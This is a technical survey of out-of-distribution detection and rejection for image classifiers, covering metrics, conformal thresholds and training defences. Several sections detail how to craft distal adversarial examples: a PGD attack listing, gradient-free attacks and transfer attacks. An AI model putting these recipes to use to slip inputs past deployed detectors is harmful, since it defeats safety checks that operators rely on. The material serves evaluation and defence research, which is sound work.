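Conformal prediction methods use held-out scores to set thresholds with guaranteed error rates. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) gives the usual rule. Each of N held-out inputs gets a score that is higher for more unusual inputs, and the cut-off is the ⌈(1 − α)(N + 1)⌉-th smallest score, where α is the tolerated rejection rate and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. A new legitimate input then passes with probability at least 1 − α.

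If the score is minus the confidence, N = 1,000 and α = 1%, the cut-off is the 991st smallest score, which corresponds to the 10th smallest confidence. This is one place lower than in the simple procedure, and it brings the average rejection rate to 10/1,001, just under 1%.

This guarantee holds on average over possible held-out samples. For the one sample a tester has, the rejection rate still has about a 46% chance of exceeding 1%. *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) criticises earlier conformal detectors on this point. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) states that the standard guarantee controls only the mean of the beta distribution, whose tail describes the unlucky samples.

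*Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) uses a stricter method, choosing τ so that the rejection rate is at most α with probability at least 1 − δ. For 1,000 held-out images, α = 1% and δ = 5%, the beta distribution gives the fifth smallest confidence as the threshold. The average rejection rate is then only 0.5%, but because τ is lower, the classifier may accept more noise. With 10,000 images, the threshold is the 84th smallest confidence, and the average rejection rate rises to 0.84%. With fewer than 299 images, even the smallest confidence is too high to give this assurance for the same α and δ.

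Novello and colleagues apply a related correction to the metrics. They raise the measured share of rejected legitimate inputs so that, with a chosen probability, it is not an underestimate at any threshold, and then recompute the AUROC. At a probability of 99%, this lowered most AUROCs on the OpenOOD benchmark by one to two points. For example, the AUROC of the detector that uses the largest softmax probability fell from 91.0% to 89.98% for CIFAR-10 against very different datasets. The two best detectors in their table for this task were only 0.04 points apart. The correction affected all detectors similarly and did not change the order of those two, but its size shows that a 0.04-point lead means little.

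All of these guarantees assume that the held-out and future legitimate inputs are exchangeable, which roughly means that they come from the same source in no particular order. If users start to send darker photographs, the true rejection rate can move well outside the calculated range. The guarantees also cover only legitimate inputs. A conformal threshold guarantees no upper limit on the share of distal adversarial examples that pass, because an attacker does not draw inputs from the same source as the held-out data.

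### Ties at a confidence of 1.0

Ordinary networks are often so confident that the computed value rounds to exactly 1. The confidence equals 1/(1 + S), where S is the sum of exp(z_k − z_m) over all classes k other than the top class m, and z_k is the logit of class k. For a two-class network, it rounds to 1 once the logits differ by about 17 in 32-bit arithmetic, or about 8 in 16-bit arithmetic.

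Suppose that 995 of 1,000 held-out confidences are exactly 1.0. The threshold τ, which is the 11th smallest confidence, is then also 1.0. The rule c(x) ≥ τ accepts 99.5% of the clean images, along with every distal adversarial example that reaches 1.0. If the software tests c(x) > τ instead, it rejects every input. A tester should therefore report both the target TPR and the TPR that the threshold achieves. Ties also make the beta law inaccurate, but this doesn't harm users, because the rule c(x) ≥ τ then rejects fewer legitimate inputs than the law predicts.

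Ranking inputs by S solves most of the problem. A smaller S means higher confidence, and 32-bit numbers can represent distinct values of S that are far too small to change the sum 1 + S.

Ties also affect the AUROC, because it counts each tie as half. A classifier that gives every input the same confidence has an AUROC of 50%, even though it separates nothing. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020) discusses a conservative version for cases where limited numerical precision makes confidences indistinguishable. This version gives ties no credit, so the same classifier gets 0%.

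### From the FPR to the share of bad inputs accepted

The FPR is a share of the OOD inputs. An operator may care more about the share of accepted inputs that are OOD, and this depends on how common they are. If a proportion π of incoming inputs is OOD, the share is

π · FPR / (π · FPR + (1 − π) · TPR).

Suppose a threshold accepts 5% of OOD inputs (the FPR) and 99% of in-distribution inputs (the TPR). If π is the share of all inputs that are OOD, then OOD inputs make up about 0.05% of accepted inputs when π is 1%, 4.8% when π is 50%, and 31% when π is 90%. An operator can estimate π from past traffic for natural OOD inputs, but attackers can raise it by sending more inputs, and they may need only one success. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 14 attempts passes is 51%.

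The same arithmetic applies to rejections. If 1% of inputs are OOD, a TPR of 99% and an FPR of 5% look good, but about half of the rejected inputs that staff review will be legitimate.

*What Information Matters?* and *GOLD* both warn that AUROC can be overly optimistic when OOD inputs are rare, and recommend the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR). Precision here is the share of flagged inputs that are OOD, and recall is the share of OOD inputs that are flagged. *OpenMIBOOD* computes one AUPR with legitimate inputs as positives and another with OOD inputs as positives, then combines them into a single figure. But precision depends on the mix of inputs in the test, so *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* reports it separately for each proportion of OOD inputs. In a distal test, the tester decides how many noise images to attack, so the AUPR would partly reflect that decision.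 A TPR and an FPR at a stated threshold are more useful, because operators can put their own π into the formula.

*FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) raises a different objection for object detection, where a network draws boxes around the objects in a scene. AUROC and the FPR at 95% TPR don't account for unknown objects that the detector ignores altogether, so the paper adopts measures from open-set detection that count these omissions. The objection doesn't apply to a whole-image classifier, because it assigns a confidence to every input.

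### Robust test error with rejection

The FPR does not cover mistakes that the classifier makes without an attacker's help. To include them, Stutz and colleagues extend robust test error, the share of test images for which some allowed perturbation leads to a wrong label. Let f(x) be the predicted label, y_n the true label of test image x_n, δ a perturbation of size at most ε, and 1[·] a function that is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Their definition is

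RErr(τ) = Σ_n max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε, c(x_n+δ) ≥ τ} 1[f(x_n+δ) ≠ y_n] / Σ_n max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} 1[c(x_n+δ) ≥ τ].

The numerator is the number of images with at least one version, perturbed or not, that the classifier accepts and mislabels. The denominator is the number of images with at least one version that the classifier accepts. When τ = 0, the classifier accepts everything, so the formula reduces to ordinary robust test error.

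Nobody can check every perturbation, so Stutz and colleagues use only two versions of each image, the original and the most confident adversarial example from all their attacks. If the attack is perfect, this gives an upper bound on RErr(τ), because the denominator may miss images for which only some other version would pass the threshold. A weak attack can make the result too low.

Suppose a classifier labels 90 of 100 test images correctly and accepts all 90. The attack turns 30 of these into accepted errors. Before the attack, the classifier accepts six of the ten images it mislabels and rejects the other four. The attack gets three of those four accepted with a wrong label. The robust error is therefore (30 + 6 + 3) / (90 + 6 + 3) = 39/99, or 39.4%. The FPR counts only the 30 successful attacks on the 90 correctly classified images, so it is 33.3%.

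The published FPRs seem to divide by all attacked images instead, which would give 30% here. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, Stutz and colleagues report a robust error of 100.0% but an FPR of 93.0%. The gap roughly equals the share of images that the network mislabels without any attack. It is wider for less accurate classifiers, such as an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with a robust error of 62.7% and an FPR of 47.6%.

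Classifiers can also rank differently by robust error at a fixed TPR than by AUROC. Stutz and colleagues trained seven versions of their SVHN classifier that differed in one setting. The version with the highest AUROC, 0.74, had a robust error of 43.0% at 99% TPR. The version with the lowest robust error, 32.8%, had an AUROC of 0.64.

In *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart*, Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) set the threshold to reject at most 5% of correctly classified inputs, then measure accuracy on the inputs the classifier accepts. They argue that a classifier should reject inputs it would mislabel, perturbed or not, because adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models label more than half of adversarial inputs correctly. Under a ten-step gradient attack, rejecting low-confidence inputs raised accuracy from 53.58% to 57.23% for one such model, but lowered it from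 0.22% to 0.18% for a model without adversarial training.

Robust error and accuracy both compare a prediction with a true label. Distal adversarial examples have no true label, so Stutz and colleagues report the plain false-positive rate for them.

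## Crafting distal adversarial examples

The false-positive rate for distal examples depends on the attack as well as the classifier. An attack starts from a seed s and searches for a perturbation δ that maximises the confidence c(s + δ) while keeping s + δ inside an allowed set. The tester must choose the seeds, the objective, the allowed set and the optimiser.

### Seeds

The simplest seed is uniform noise, which Stutz and colleagues use. Every pixel value is an independent random number between 0 and 1. Nearly every 32 × 32 colour seed has an average brightness between 0.49 and 0.51, because the average of its 3,072 values has a standard deviation of only 0.005. Neighbouring pixels are also unrelated, whereas in photographs they tend to be similar.

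Hein and colleagues use seeds with more structure. Half start as uniform noise and half as training images with shuffled pixels, which keep the original mix of dark and bright values but no longer show anything. A Gaussian filter with a width between 1.0 and 2.5 pixels then replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings, producing a pattern of soft blobs. This also reduces the contrast: for uniform noise, a filter of width 1 lowers the standard deviation of the pixel values from 0.29 to about 0.08, and one of width 2.5 lowers it to about 0.03. The last step therefore stretches the values to span the range from 0 to 1 again.

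Which kind of seed is harder to reject depends on the classifier. In the earlier results from Rashid and colleagues, some classifiers accepted more uniform noise and others accepted more smoothed noise. A tester who uses both kinds should report a separate rate for each.

### Objective

Hein and colleagues maximise the logarithm of the confidence c rather than c itself. For an attack that uses only the sign of each gradient component, the choice makes no difference, because the gradient of log c is the gradient of c divided by c, and c is positive.

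Both versions follow whichever class currently has the highest probability, which can lead the search away from the class that could reach the highest confidence. Suppose a seed gives class A a probability of 0.40 and class B 0.35, and that within the allowed set A can reach at most 0.60 while B can reach 0.99. An attack that starts at the seed will probably increase A's probability and stop at 0.60. Restarts from other points help because B may be more probable than A at some of them. A more thorough method is to run one targeted attack per class and keep the most confident result. Stutz and colleagues attribute a version of this method to Goodfellow, Qin and Berthelot (2019), and avoid the extra runs by taking the maximum over classes inside the objective.

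Targeted attacks can run into vanishing gradients. With logits z₁ to z_K, the gradient of class k's probability is

∇p_k = p_k · Σ_j p_j (∇z_k − ∇z_j).

If class k's logit is far below the largest logit, p_k is tiny and so is the gradient. The gradient's sign is still correct, so the attack stalls only when the gradient rounds to zero. This happens when class k's logit is about 17 below the largest in 16-bit arithmetic, and about 100 below in 32-bit arithmetic. Taking the logarithm removes the factor p_k from the gradient and avoids this problem, provided the software computes log p_k directly from the logits.

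A computed confidence of exactly 1.0 cannot rise further. This is a serious obstacle to crafting an ordinary adversarial example, because the attack has to move the input away from a class to which the network already assigns full confidence. For a distal example, a confidence of 1.0 usually means that the attack has succeeded, so the limit matters only if the threshold is also extremely close to 1.

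The logit margin avoids both kinds of rounding. It is the lead of one class over the best of the others, M = z_m − max_{k≠m} z_k. SecML-Torch's *Source code for secmlt.optimization.losses*, part of a library of attacks, defines a loss equal to minus this margin, with the true class as m. Noise has no true class, so the tester uses the leading class or a chosen target. The margin determines the confidence only approximately:

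1 / (1 + (K − 1)·exp(−M)) ≤ c ≤ 1 / (1 + exp(−M)).

With ten classes and a margin of 4.6, the confidence can range from 0.92 to 0.99. An attack can therefore use the margin to choose its direction, but it should select the image to keep by its confidence, because the rejection rule compares the confidence with τ.

### Allowed set

The perturbed image must usually stay in the part of the L∞ ball around the seed that lies inside the image box. With uniform seeds, each pixel can vary over an average of 6% of the brightness range when ε = 0.03 and 51% when ε = 0.3.

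The smaller ball reliably keeps the image looking like noise, but the larger one does not. At ε = 0.3, an attack could brighten the pixels along the strokes of a 7 and darken all the others. The strokes would then have an average brightness of about 0.75 against a background of about 0.25, and a person would probably see the digit. Hein and colleagues found no such structure in the images their attack produced at this radius. Their finding covers only those images, so anyone who uses ε = 0.3 should inspect the images that the classifier accepts.

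Without a norm ball to constrain it, the attack can search the whole image box. This is the most demanding test of the classifier, but it also makes the problem worse.

### Why small changes are enough

A change of 0.03 per pixel is hard to see, yet it can move the confidence a long way because there are so many pixels. Suppose that a classifier has two classes and that the difference between their logits is linear, w · x + b. The attack can change each pixel by at most ε. The best it can do is to raise every pixel with a positive weight by ε and lower every pixel with a negative weight by ε, which changes the difference by

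ε · Σ|w_i| = ε · d · (mean absolute weight),

where d is the number of pixel values. With d = 3,072, a mean absolute weight of 0.05 and ε = 0.03, the change is 4.6. If the logits were equal at the seed, the confidence rises from 0.50 to 0.99. Some pixels are too close to 0 or 1 to move by the full amount, but for uniform seeds this costs only about 1.5% of the change.

Random changes of the same size have little effect because they mostly cancel out. If every weight has an absolute value of 0.05 and each pixel moves up or down by 0.03 at random, the logit difference typically changes by 0.08 and the confidence reaches 0.52. The best of 5,000 random attempts would reach about 0.58.

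Goodfellow and colleagues used this argument to explain ordinary adversarial examples. It applies equally well to noise, since it doesn't require the seed to be a real image. A neural network is linear only within each of its regions, so the best direction changes as the image moves between them. Attacks therefore take many small steps and recompute the gradient at each one.

### The complete attack

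The procedure below follows the version of projected gradient descent (PGD) that Stutz and colleagues describe, and adds the seeds and the final count. F is the objective and c is the confidence. "Project" means to limit every component of δ to the range from −ε to ε and then every pixel of s + δ to the range from 0 to 1.

```
input: threshold τ, radius ε, number of seeds m, random restarts R,
       steps T, step size γ, momentum β, reduction factor a > 1

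accepted = 0
for each of the m seeds s:
    best = c(s)
    for r = 0, 1, ..., R:
        if r = 0:  δ = 0
        else:      δ = project(random perturbation)
        v = 0
        step = γ
        best = max(best, c(s + δ))
        repeat T times:
            g = sign of the gradient of F at s + δ
            v = β·v + (1 − β)·g
            trial = project(δ + step·v)
            best = max(best, c(s + trial))
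            if F(s + trial) > F(s + δ):  δ = trial
            else:                        step = step / a
    if best ≥ τ:  accepted = accepted + 1

return accepted / m
```

Momentum is the running average v, which smooths out changes in the gradient from step to step. Backtracking is the test near the end of the inner loop. The attack takes a step only if the objective improves; otherwise it stays where it is and shortens the next step. For their main confidence attack, Stutz and colleagues set γ = 0.001, β = 0.9 and a = 1.1. The step length never grows, and with this value of a, 24 rejected steps shorten it by a factor of about ten.

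They compared these components on an adversarially trained house-number classifier, using perturbed test images instead of noise. The robust error was 46.2% after 200 steps with momentum and backtracking, 38.1% after 300 steps with momentum alone, and 30.8% after 300 steps with neither. The step counts differ because backtracking runs the network an extra time at each step.

Momentum may not help on every network. Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2020) found in *Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy to Improve Standard and Strict Blackbox Attack* that it made their attacks on ImageNet networks worse when they started from noise, so they left it out of their baseline. It is easy to run the attack with and without momentum and keep the better result for each seed.

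If the attack initializes δ by drawing each component uniformly between −ε and ε, at least one of the 3,072 components will almost certainly be close to the limit, so every starting point is nearly the same L∞ distance from the seed. Stutz and colleagues instead draw a random direction and scale it so that its largest component is a random fraction of ε. Their starting points therefore cover all distances from zero to ε.

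The step size has to suit the radius. With γ = 0.001 and β = 0.9, an attack whose gradient never changes sign needs 39 steps to move a pixel by 0.03 and 309 steps to move it by 0.3. A 200-step attack that starts at the centre of a ball of radius 0.3 therefore can't reach the edge.

### A true class for noise

The attack by Stutz and colleagues maximises the confidence in any class except the true class y, max_{k≠y} p_k. Their paper gives the same formula for distal examples, although noise has no true class. If a tester gave each seed an arbitrary label, the attack would ignore that class. This could matter a great deal if the classifier is overconfident about only one class. For example, if it labels noise as "1" and the tester assigns one of ten labels at random, the attack on one seed in ten would ignore the only class that could succeed.

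The code that Stutz and colleagues released avoids this problem. Its example script for distal attacks runs the same PGD attack on random images, but replaces the objective with one that maximises the largest log-probability over all classes, so no class is left out. The evaluation still takes a list of labels, but they belong to the clean test images. It uses them to find which of those images were classified correctly and to set the threshold.

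The README contains two versions of this example, which can report different false-positive rates (FPRs). Both run the attack five times on each of 100 noise images. The first passes the attack's final objective values to the evaluation, which then uses the strongest of the five attempts for each image. The second omits these values, so the evaluation averages over all attempts. If each attempt had an independent 20% chance of success, the first version would report an FPR of about 67% and the second 20%. Testing whether an attacker can get past the threshold requires the first version.

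### Two recipes compared

Hein and colleagues call their attacked images "adversarial noise", while Stutz and colleagues call theirs "distal adversarial examples". The table compares the two tests and their results for ordinarily trained networks.

| | Hein and colleagues | Stutz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds | Uniform noise and shuffled training images, smoothed and rescaled | Uniform noise |
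| Radius ε | 0.3 on all datasets | 0.3 on MNIST, 0.03 on SVHN and CIFAR-10 |
| Threshold | 95% TPR | 99% TPR, counting only correctly classified images |
| FPR on MNIST | 100% | 100% |
| FPR on SVHN | 100% | 87.1% |
| FPR on CIFAR-10 | 100% | 83.3% |

Hein and colleagues take 200 steps of size 0.0075, which total 1.5, or five times the radius, so the attack can reach the edge of the ball and change direction. The distal example in Stutz and colleagues' MNIST code uses 40 steps with an initial step size of 0.05.

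The lower FPR in the last row is probably due to the smaller radius, so it is not evidence that the CIFAR-10 network of Stutz and colleagues is more robust. The network's threshold is set at a higher TPR, which by itself would tend to raise the FPR. In the linear example, increasing ε from 0.03 to 0.3 multiplies the possible change in the logits by ten, or by about 8.6 within the limits of the image box. But the seeds, the networks and their training also differ, so the published figures cannot show how much each factor contributes. On MNIST the radius is the same, but both rates are at their maximum, so they cannot show which attack is stronger. A fair comparison would run the same recipe on both networks and set both thresholds by the same rule.

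Hein and colleagues also measured the FPR on their noise seeds before the attack. For ordinary networks it was 0.0% on MNIST, 32.5% on SVHN, 81.8% on CIFAR-10 and 92.8% on CIFAR-100. After the attack it was 100% on all four. The search therefore accounts for the whole failure on MNIST, but only 7.2 percentage points of it on CIFAR-100.

### Attacks without gradients

An attacker with black-box access can't compute the gradient directly, but can estimate it from queries. For the linear classifier above, changing one pixel at a time reveals the sign of every weight in 3,073 queries, and a single step then raises the confidence to 0.99. Such attacks are also useful to testers with full access to a network, because a defence may make the gradients useless without lowering the confidence.

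Stutz and colleagues adapted several gradient-free attacks to maximise confidence. One estimates the gradient from a population of 50 random perturbations and proceeds like PGD, so 1,000 steps take at least 50,000 queries. Another, the Square attack, makes random changes to square patches of the image and keeps those that improve the objective, for up to 5,000 iterations. Stutz and colleagues used these attacks to perturb test images, but to use them on noise, a tester only has to change the starting image and let the objective include every class. Evolutionary search and scaling noise images, both described earlier, also work without gradients.

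### Transfer between models

An attacker with no access to the target network can craft images on a substitute network and hope that they also work on the target. Inkawhich and colleagues tested this with 4,000 distal examples for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They started each image from random noise, chose a random target class, and ran 200 steps on a ResNet-50 network with no limit on how far the image could move from the starting noise. They then gave the images to two networks with different designs, DenseNet-121 and VGG16.

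Their baseline was targeted PGD, which considers only the output of the substitute network. Their own attack also uses its intermediate layers. For selected layers they trained small auxiliary classifiers that estimate, from the activations f_ℓ(x) in layer ℓ, the probability that an image belongs to class y. The attack maximises

Σ_ℓ λ_ℓ · [ p(y | f_ℓ(s + δ)) + η · ‖f_ℓ(s + δ) − f_ℓ(s)‖ / ‖f_ℓ(s)‖ ] − κ · H(s + δ, y).

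The first term makes the activations resemble those of the target class, and the second moves them away from those of the seed. H is the cross-entropy loss for the target class at the output, and λ_ℓ, η and κ are weights. The table shows how often the other network ranked the target class first (top-1) or in the top five (top-5).

| Attack on ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121, top-1 | DenseNet-121, top-5 | VGG16, top-1 | VGG16, top-5 |
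|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted PGD | 10.1% | 21.0% | 6.1% | 13.4% |
| Output and one intermediate layer | 46.9% | 68.1% | 30.6% | 50.6% |
| Output and four intermediate layers | 65.8% | 85.3% | 48.1% | 73.0% |

Guessing would give a top-1 rate of 0.1%, so even the baseline transfers far better than chance. Measurements on ordinary adversarial examples suggest why using intermediate layers helps. An attack on the output alone strongly affected only the last few layers of ResNet-50 and had little effect inside DenseNet-121, while the feature-based attack changed the intermediate layers of both networks.

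These percentages measure how often the second network predicts the target class, whatever its confidence, so they are not false-positive rates. They can include images whose confidence is too low to pass a threshold, and they exclude images that get 99% confidence for some other class, which a rejection rule would accept. The second network's false-positive rate could therefore be higher or lower than its top-1 rate. Since the perturbation was unlimited, some of the images may also have acquired recognisable features of the target class.

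Transfer can also give a query attack a good starting direction. For ordinary adversarial examples crafted on ResNet-50, Inkawhich and colleagues raised the targeted success rate against DenseNet-121 from 57.9% with no queries to 92.9% with 2,000. They did not repeat the experiment with noise.

### Nonsense text

Words cannot be changed by small amounts such as 0.03, as pixel values can, so the pixel attack does not carry over directly to text. *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (Feng et al., 2018) instead used input reduction, which starts with a real input and repeatedly removes the word that matters least to the model's prediction, for as long as the prediction stays the same. The remaining words often make no sense to a person, but the models still gave the original prediction with high confidence. In one example, the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money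 on?" was reduced to the single word "did" without changing the model's answer.

Input reduction preserves a prediction but does not try to maximise confidence, so a search that does might find worse cases. To measure the FPR, a tester would set τ on complete inputs and calculate the fraction of reduced inputs that still pass. People would first have to check that the remaining words do not support the prediction, since a single word such as "terrible" can identify a negative film review.

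## Training classifiers to stay uncertain, and how they score

Ordinary training raises a classifier's confidence on the training images and does not penalize high confidence on other inputs. Between 2018 and 2020, researchers tried several ways to add such a penalty. Some trained classifiers to give low confidence on noise. Others trained them to become less confident as an attack alters a real image, or built classifiers that give a class a high probability only when there is positive evidence for it. The tests used images of 28 × 28 or 32 × 32 pixels and networks that are small by current standards, so the results may not carry over to larger models.

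### A penalty for confidence on noise

Hein and colleagues call their simpler method confidence enhancing data augmentation (CEDA). Half of each training batch consists of real images and the other half of the smoothed noise described earlier. Training minimises

average of −log p_y(x) over real images + λ · average of max_k log p_k(z) over noise images,

where y is the true class of image x and λ is a weight, set to 1 in the experiments. The first term is the usual cross-entropy loss. The second is the logarithm of the confidence on a noise image z. With ten classes it cannot fall below log(1/10) = −2.30, the value it takes when every class has a probability of 10%. Lowering the confidence on a noise image from 0.9 to 0.1 reduces this term by log 9, or 2.20.

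The noise term hardly corrects a finished network that is already almost certain about noise. Its derivative with respect to the largest logit is 1 − c, where c is the confidence, so at c = 0.999 the derivative is only 0.001. For cross-entropy with a uniform target over K classes, the derivative is c − 1/K, which is 0.899 at the same confidence with ten classes. Hein and colleagues train from scratch, which probably avoids the problem, because a newly initialised network usually starts with low confidence on everything.

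CEDA works well on new noise images of the same type. On CIFAR-10, the FPR at 95% TPR fell from 81.8% for a standard network to 0.0%, and the average confidence on noise was 10.0%, which is uniform over the ten classes. But when PGD searched within an L∞ distance of 0.3 from each noise image, the average confidence rose to 98.5% and the FPR to 98.3%. CEDA controls the confidence at the sampled points but not how steeply it rises between them. In the earlier linear example, a network with equal logits at the seed reaches a confidence of 0.99 after a change of only 0.03 per pixel value. Training on the seed alone would not correct this, because the confidence there is already uniform.

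### A penalty for the worst point near noise

Adversarial confidence enhanced training (ACET) therefore applies the penalty to the most confident point near each noise image. It replaces the noise term with

λ · average over noise images z of max_{‖u − z‖∞ ≤ 0.3} max_k log p_k(u).

For each noise image, training uses 40 steps of PGD to search for the point u with the highest confidence, then lowers the confidence at that point. The search makes training much slower, about as slow as ordinary adversarial training.

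The table gives the FPR at 95% TPR for adversarial noise, which Hein and colleagues produced with 200 PGD steps.

| Training | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| CEDA | 0.2% | 94.0% | 98.3% | 98.5% |
| ACET | 4.2% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

ACET achieved this while staying about as accurate and as confident on legitimate images as the standard network. On CIFAR-10, its test error was 8.44%, compared with 8.87% for the standard network, and its average confidence on test images was 94.8%, compared with 94.9%.

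On MNIST, however, CEDA did slightly better than ACET. Training on random noise images may be enough to teach a digit classifier what noise looks like. The CEDA network's output may also be so flat around those images that PGD had no useful gradient to follow, in which case 0.2% would be too low. Running a gradient-free attack could distinguish between these explanations.

The test also uses the same kind of noise, the same radius and the same objective as the training, and differs only in taking more steps. The low figures for ACET therefore show that it handles new noise images of that kind and a longer search. They are weaker evidence of how it responds to other inputs far from the data.

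### Inputs that differ from the training noise

Hein and colleagues also tested ACET on the scaled and clipped noise described earlier. Its house-number classifier gave more than 95% confidence to 50.2% of these images, although it had accepted none of the adversarial noise. The median scaling factor was 49.8, which sets about 98% of the values to 1, so a typical image in this experiment was almost entirely white. The training noise contained nothing similar. ACET's CIFAR-10 classifier gave more than 95% confidence to 3.4% of the scaled noise images, compared with 99.9% after standard training.

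The share of meaningless images classified with over 95% confidence equals the false-positive rate only if the classifier's rejection threshold is 0.95, and the actual threshold may differ. Still, the result suggests that a classifier trained with ACET can be much more confident on other meaningless images than on the noise used in training.

Real images from outside the classes are another test. The table gives the FPR at 95% TPR for the CIFAR-10 classifiers.

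| Input | Standard | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 81.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial noise | 100.0% | 98.3% | 0.8% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 78.3% | 14.6% | 11.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.5% | 72.0% | 71.1% |
| Classrooms (LSUN) | 66.7% | 68.0% | 67.7% |
| ImageNet without classes similar to CIFAR-10 | 69.8% | 70.4% | 67.8% |
| Adversarially perturbed test images | 100.0% | 100.0% | 59.0% |

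ACET almost eliminated false positives on adversarial noise but still accepted 71.1% of CIFAR-100 images, about the same share as the standard network. Like the training images, CIFAR-100 images are small colour photographs of objects, so noise is a poor substitute for them in training. Noise training helped a great deal on house numbers, which have a simpler structure. ACET also helped the classifier trained on house numbers, lowering its FPR on classroom photographs from 32.4% to 1.2%.

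The last row of the table is more surprising because ACET reduced the FPR on perturbed photographs from 100.0% to 59.0% without ever training on them. The FPR fell from 100.0% to 27.9% on SVHN, but only to 97.5% on CIFAR-100. This side effect is too inconsistent to count as a defence against ordinary adversarial examples.

### Targets that fade with the size of the perturbation

Stutz and colleagues' confidence-calibrated adversarial training (CCAT) starts from real images, never from noise, and trains the classifier to become less certain the more an attack changes the image.

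Half of each batch consists of clean images with their ordinary labels. For the other half, a 40-step attack perturbs each image to maximise the probability of a wrong class. Standard adversarial training would now demand full confidence in the true class. CCAT instead uses a target that mixes the true label with a uniform distribution. For an image with true class y, perturbation δ and K classes, the target is

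ỹ = λ(δ) · onehot(y) + (1 − λ(δ)) / K,

λ(δ) = (1 − min(1, ‖δ‖∞ / ε))^ρ,

where onehot(y) gives probability 1 to the true class and 0 to all others, ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any pixel value, and ρ determines how fast the target becomes uniform. The λ here depends on the perturbation and has nothing to do with the fixed weight λ in CEDA. The training loss is the cross-entropy between this target and the network's output.

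Stutz and colleagues use ε = 0.03 for colour images and ρ = 10. If the attack changes an image by at most 0.003, then λ = 0.9¹⁰ = 0.35, and the true class gets a target of 0.35 + 0.65/10 = 0.41. The other nine classes get 0.065 each. The table compares this schedule with ρ = 1.

| Largest change to a pixel value | Target for the true class, ρ = 10 | Target for the true class, ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
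| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.003 | 0.41 | 0.91 |
| 0.006 | 0.20 | 0.82 |
| 0.015 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

With ρ = 10, the target drops to 0.41 before the change reaches a single brightness level in an ordinary image file (about 0.004). From half the radius onwards, the target is practically uniform. This steep schedule leaves a wide zone of nearly uniform predictions inside the ball, and Stutz and colleagues expect the network to continue this pattern outside it. They argue that a network cannot sensibly extend high confidence in one class in every direction, because it will eventually reach images of other classes, while a uniform prediction makes sense almost everywhere that has no training data.

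For example, as an image of a 2 gradually blends into an image of a 7, an adversarially trained network stays confident, even on blends that look like neither digit. The CCAT network's confidence quickly falls to that of a uniform prediction between the two images and rises again only near the 7.

CCAT also avoids a conflict that can make adversarial training less accurate. Suppose the data consist of two points a distance ε apart with different labels, with 30% of examples at one point and 70% at the other. Each point lies in the other's ball, so adversarial training trains the model to predict both labels at both points. Its lowest possible error is 30%, which it gets by predicting the more common label everywhere. Stutz and colleagues prove that CCAT reaches zero error if λ at distance ε is below the smaller of p/(1 − p) and (1 − p)/p, where p is the share of examples at one point. Here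 the limit is 3/7, and the formula above gives λ = 0 at that distance, so the condition holds.

The measured errors fit this explanation. On CIFAR-10 without rejection, test error was 8.3% after ordinary training, 10.1% after CCAT, and 16.6% or 19.4% after adversarial training, depending on whether the batches included clean images.

### Detectors that use the hidden layers

A system can also reject inputs based on a score other than confidence. The detectors that Stutz and colleagues compared with CCAT leave the trained classifier unchanged and examine its hidden layers.

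Lee, Lee and colleagues, in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018), measure how far an input's features are from those of the training images. Let f(x) be the vector of features in some layer, μ_c the average feature vector of class c, and Σ the covariance matrix of the features around their class averages, shared by all classes. The score is

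M(x) = max_c −(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c),

which is minus the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class. This distance counts a deviation as large if the feature normally varies little. Suppose there are two uncorrelated features with variances of 1 and 0.01. A deviation of 0.5 in the first adds 0.25 to the squared distance, while the same deviation in the second adds 25.

The full method computes a score for several layers and adds them using weights from a logistic regression trained on normal and abnormal inputs. Before scoring each input, it also changes the input slightly in the direction that raises its score, which separates the two groups more clearly. For a CIFAR-10 network and house-number images, Lee and colleagues report rejection rates that correspond to an FPR at 95% TPR of 67.5% for the largest softmax probability, 45.5% for the basic Mahalanobis score and 3.6%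 for the full method. The tuning for these figures used 1,000 house-number images, so the detector had already seen the kind of input it was tested on.

Ma and colleagues (2018) introduced local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) as a detection score. If the data around a point fill an m-dimensional surface evenly, the number of neighbours within distance r grows in proportion to r^m. For example, if a point has 10 neighbours within distance 1 and 80 within distance 2, doubling the distance multiplies the count by 8 = 2³, so the local dimensionality is 3. The detector estimates LID from an input's nearest neighbours in each layer's feature space, and a logistic regression learns which combinations of these estimates indicate an abnormal input.

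### Distal examples and ordinary adversarial examples

Stutz and colleagues tested all these methods with the threshold set for a 99% TPR. The first three numeric columns in the table give the FPR on distal adversarial examples. The last column gives the robust error with rejection on CIFAR-10 test images that an attack may change by up to 0.03. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training, and MSD is adversarial training against three types of perturbation at once. A dash means the paper gives no figure.

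| Method | Distal FPR, MNIST | Distal FPR, SVHN | Distal FPR, CIFAR-10 | Robust error, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 100.0% | 87.1% | 83.3% | 100.0% |
| Adversarial training, half clean images | 100.0% | 86.3% | 75.0% | 62.7% |
| Adversarial training, no clean images | 100.0% | 81.0% | 72.5% | 59.9% |
| TRADES | 100.0% | – | 76.2% | 43.5% |
| MSD | 100.0% | – | 76.7% | 53.2% |
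| CCAT | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 68.4% |
| LID | – | 8.6% | 0.1% | 99.0% |
| Mahalanobis | – | 0.0% | 2.4% | 94.1% |

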